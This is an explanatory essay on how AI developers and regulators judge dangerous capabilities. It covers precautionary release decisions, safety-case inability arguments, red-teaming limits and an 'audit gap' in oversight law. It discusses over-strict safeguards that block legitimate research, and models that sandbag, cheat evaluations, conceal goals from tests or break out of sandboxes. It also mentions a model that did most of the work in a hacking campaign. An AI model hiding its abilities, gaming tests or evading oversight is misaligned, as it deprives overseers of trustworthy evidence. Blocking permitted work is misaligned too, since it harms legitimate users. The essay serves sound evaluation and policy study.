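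The mistakes also affect different people. A needlessly strict safeguard annoys customers, who soon complain to the developer. A missed capability may go unnoticed until somebody uses it, and most of the victims may not be customers. Developers therefore have more reason to correct excessive caution than insufficient caution.

Excessive caution can still block legitimate work. Anthropic releases the same model to the public as Claude Fable, with strict safeguards, and to vetted users as Claude Mythos, with looser ones. Fable's safeguards block most biology research and high-risk security work, and an older model answers those requests instead. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards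 just as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

Restricting a model also blocks some defenders. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2's tighter limits hamper some legitimate vulnerability research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results at finding flaws. A security team without access to such a model may leave flaws for attackers to find. Vetting programmes reduce this risk, but only for organisations that apply and qualify.

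### How practice became more cautious

Anthropic applied the precautionary rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to make a model's weights harder to steal and to keep people from using the model to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections". Its policy required stronger protections both for models that had reached a capability threshold and for models it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

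Anthropic also claimed to have ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, despite promising in 2023 to do so before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. That may answer the charge of a broken promise, but readers still couldn't judge how far the model was from needing protections that Anthropic had not publicly described.

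In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run commands. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but that the company had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" and treat it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive protections would have been deeply irresponsible. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the decision as a model for other developers.

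Both companies made these decisions at release, but in August 2026 OpenAI applied the precautionary rule to Astra while still developing it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, states, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities under our Preparedness Framework". A model can meet the critical threshold by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)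 still described the evidence as preliminary.

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also took control of a computer through a hardened browser. Under the permissive rule, OpenAI would have had no reason to tighten its controls until it had this evidence, 25 days after its first announcement.

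Two days after the Critical designation, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release, with stronger safeguards and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber capabilities. In all these cases, the developer's caution determined how it protected the model and sometimes the timing of the release, but the model still reached the public.

### Where developers still give the model the benefit of the doubt

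In November 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement. It was the first publicly released OpenAI model at that level. thezvi doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating for biology but isn't confident of that.

Anthropic has faced the same difficulty with its higher thresholds. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that crossing it was hard to rule out with confidence. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but fell short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic held the judgement about CB-2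 "with some uncertainty" and kept its existing biological safeguards. A strict precautionary rule would have required it to treat CB-2 as reached.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that teams used the model to plan projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 13 of the 16 participants in the virus project said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because a developer that hasn't set a limit beforehand can call almost any result not high enough.

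thezvi disagrees with Anthropic about AI research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as three. thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore couldn't be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold. The estimate was for a different internal model, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. But thezvi describes the two models as reasonably close, and such a wide range is weak support for a confident exclusion.

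These cases suggest that developers are most willing to assume a capability is present when they already have the protections it would require. Anthropic, for example, had prepared its ASL-3 protections before it needed to decide about Claude Opus 4. Astra is the main exception, because OpenAI had to slow its own work while it built the safeguards.

Developers can also take precautions that don't depend on interpreting a test result, such as fixed delays. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it would use a new frontier model to improve later ones. But a fixed delay may end before anyone has resolved the danger, and it can put a developer behind its competitors. OpenAI said its own pause in September had hurt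 its competitive position.

### The inability argument, step by step

A developer that wants to rule out a capability has to explain why its tests justify that conclusion, and a safety case is one way to set out the explanation. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers maintain one from the start of a system's development until the system's retirement.

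In an inability argument, the developer claims that its model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote one for cyberattacks. They divide a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. The main steps are:

| Step | What the developer must show | Main evidence |
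|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Neither familiar nor new kinds of cyberattack create unacceptable risk | Tests for familiar attacks, monitoring for new ones |
| Threat models | The list includes the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Earlier research, outside review |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these tasks can't provide the dangerous help | Human scores, expert judgement |
| Test set-ups | The tests cover the ways an attacker might use the model | Expert judgement |
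| Results | The model scored below the limit in every set-up | Red-team and evaluation results |
| Elicitation | Testers drew out the model's ability, and it did not sandbag | Transcripts, further training, independent review |

One example is a person with no technical expertise who wants to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, which could include a hospital. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of the next most skilled attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks for testing this are exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. To set the limit for these tasks, evaluators should measure how well novices and apprentices do on them with only an internet search. Evaluators start with the easiest threat models, because a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a harder one.

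Red-team results are direct evidence only for the fifth step of the argument. The testers' transcripts also help at the sixth, where the developer has to show that the failures weren't the testers' fault. Even if every attack fails, the other claims remain unsupported. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks their model does badly, and that a government may have private data on software flaws and could use it to train the model better than the evaluators did.

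The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers assign probabilities instead. If each of the six steps independently had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all six were would be about 74%. A developer would need about 99% confidence in each step to reach 94% overall.

Some parts of the template are out of date. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but that is no longer a safe assumption after OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a similar sketch and warns that such an argument might not be sound even for near-term systems. But the template is still useful because it shows critics exactly which claim to dispute.

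Once a model passes the capability tests, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did this for Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring have to handle the attacks that the model doesn't refuse. The developer then relies on a different null result, its red team's failure to find a reliable way past all of these protections together. So a developer that treats a capability as present still has to interpret failed attacks.

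### Evidence that red-teaming cannot supply

A developer can make a dangerous capability less likely by removing hazardous material from the training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats from the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in with up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and an agent with a search engine may find such information itself. Filtering is also much less promising for cyberattacks, because a developer can't remove the programming knowledge they require without ruining the product.

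Comparisons with earlier models can show whether a new one is likely to be near a threshold. METR used such comparisons when cheating spoiled its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. The clearest benefit of these comparisons has been advance warning. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged that the model didn't need ASL-3 protections but that its successors might, and it had them ready for Claude Opus 4. Goemans and colleagues also use trends to argue that a model isn't sandbagging, since one that could hold back even after evaluators trained it on the task would probably have made a sudden leap in ability.

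But capabilities sometimes leap suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra then took it over. An evaluator who had relied on Sol's failures would have badly underestimated Astra.

Researchers can also use probes to inspect a model's internal activity. The best results that *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites come from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such probes could help evaluators catch a model that is hiding an ability. But a probe for deception can't reveal an ability that testers failed to draw out because of a poor prompt or a small budget. False alarms are also a problem, as the blue team found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

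Outside testers can repeat the developer's work or try different tasks. Someone who saw only OpenAI's biology scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, and not Sequitur Research's, would have been too confident that little had changed. The main weakness of outside testing is that testers depend on the developer for access, time and often permission to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that there is not yet any way to confirm companies' safety claims with confidence, and recommends rigorous independent audits of their systems and practices.

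Monitoring after release can reveal capabilities that every earlier test missed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, in a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. No simulation can fully provide this kind of evidence about real attackers and targets. But by the time Anthropic detected the campaign, the attackers had already broken into a few of the organisations.

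Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, because developers cannot test for attacks nobody has thought of. They want developers to have a plan for revising the safety case and taking the model offline quickly. They point out that harm may spread before anyone responds, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. These measures work poorly for models people have downloaded, because the developer cannot monitor or recall them.

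### What current rules require of testers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Signatories to its voluntary code of practice should use state-of-the-art elicitation, try to prevent sandbagging from distorting the results, and generally involve independent outside evaluators. They also have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under this moderate form of the precautionary rule, a result just below a danger threshold may not be good enough.

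With enough time and access, testers can meet most of these demands by documenting their methods, spending more on elicitation and reporting uncertainty. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides its abilities, is harder to rule out. OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch GPT-6 Astra doing this. Developers can show that they took reasonable steps against sandbagging, but not yet that those steps worked.

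The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 its AI institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements let government specialists find dangers the companies missed, but they don't let CAISI block a release. Under the agreements, nobody has to certify that a model is safe, so testing can meet their requirements.

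Some American states have also legislated. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, summarise the results and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. It doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have, but the governor vetoed it. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish an assessment or makes false statements about risk. Seth and Sankarapu are wrong to say that the law abandoned such penalties. However, it doesn't give outsiders the access they would need to check the assessment themselves.

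### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu, of the research group Lexsi Labs, argue that governments now want assurances that behavioural tests can't provide. They call the problem an "audit gap", meaning that checking a safety claim requires more access than independent evaluators have. For example, evaluators might be able to send prompts and read documents, but need to examine the model's internal activity to check the claim.

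Seth and Sankarapu looked for this gap in 21 laws, codes and policies from around the world, and found none that avoided it completely. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it mostly covers properties that testers can measure directly, such as bias and resistance to specified inputs. They gave SB 53 their worst rating.

If a model perfectly conceals a dangerous goal throughout a test, it leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so the record can't distinguish them. More prompts wouldn't help, because both models would give the same answer to each one and the likelihood ratio would stay at one.

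The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Training a model on a few correct answers often restores an ability it was hiding, so the two models may behave differently after training. Most failures also have ordinary causes, such as small budgets, that better tests can address. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for "narrow capability bounds", but say such tests can't establish "bounded catastrophic capability". They don't clearly explain how to tell the two apart. For example, the claim about untrained people and a small hospital is narrow, but the harm could be severe.

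Seth and Sankarapu's ratings also depend on how they read the laws, and they checked only four of the 21 against the primary text. California's reporting duty requires developers to describe an assessment, which they can do honestly while admitting that they can't rule out hidden objectives in their models. Seth and Sankarapu assume that it requires developers to know there are none. They acknowledge that lawmakers may have deliberately asked for a documented process because proof was unavailable. In that case, the gap is between what the law requires and what some readers assume a compliant developer has proved.

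To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which evaluators work inside a secure computing environment. The evaluators would check a claim using probes, experiments that alter parts of the model's internal activity, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. Independent bodies would set the passing scores, and the evaluators would publish the result even if the claim failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some of the experiments could already work on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of checks is not yet practical for the largest models. Their example claim is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Confirming this would be useful evidence about the model's safeguards, but it wouldn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

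The usual reply to such criticism is that imperfect tests are better than none, and Seth and Sankarapu largely agree. They call behavioural tests the best evidence for many claims but want to limit how much weight regulators give them. They say they would revise their view if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without examining the models' internals.

Whether the reply is right depends on what the developer would have done without the test. Under the permissive rule, the developer would have released all 20 dangerous models with ordinary protections, so a test that catches 12 of them is clearly better than none. Under the precautionary rule, all 20 would have had strong protections by default. If the developer then removes those protections whenever the same test finds nothing, it exposes the public to the eight dangerous models the test missed. Regulators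 can require weak tests without much risk when the tests are used to find dangers, but they should ask how often a test misses dangerous models before they let developers remove protections based on a null result.
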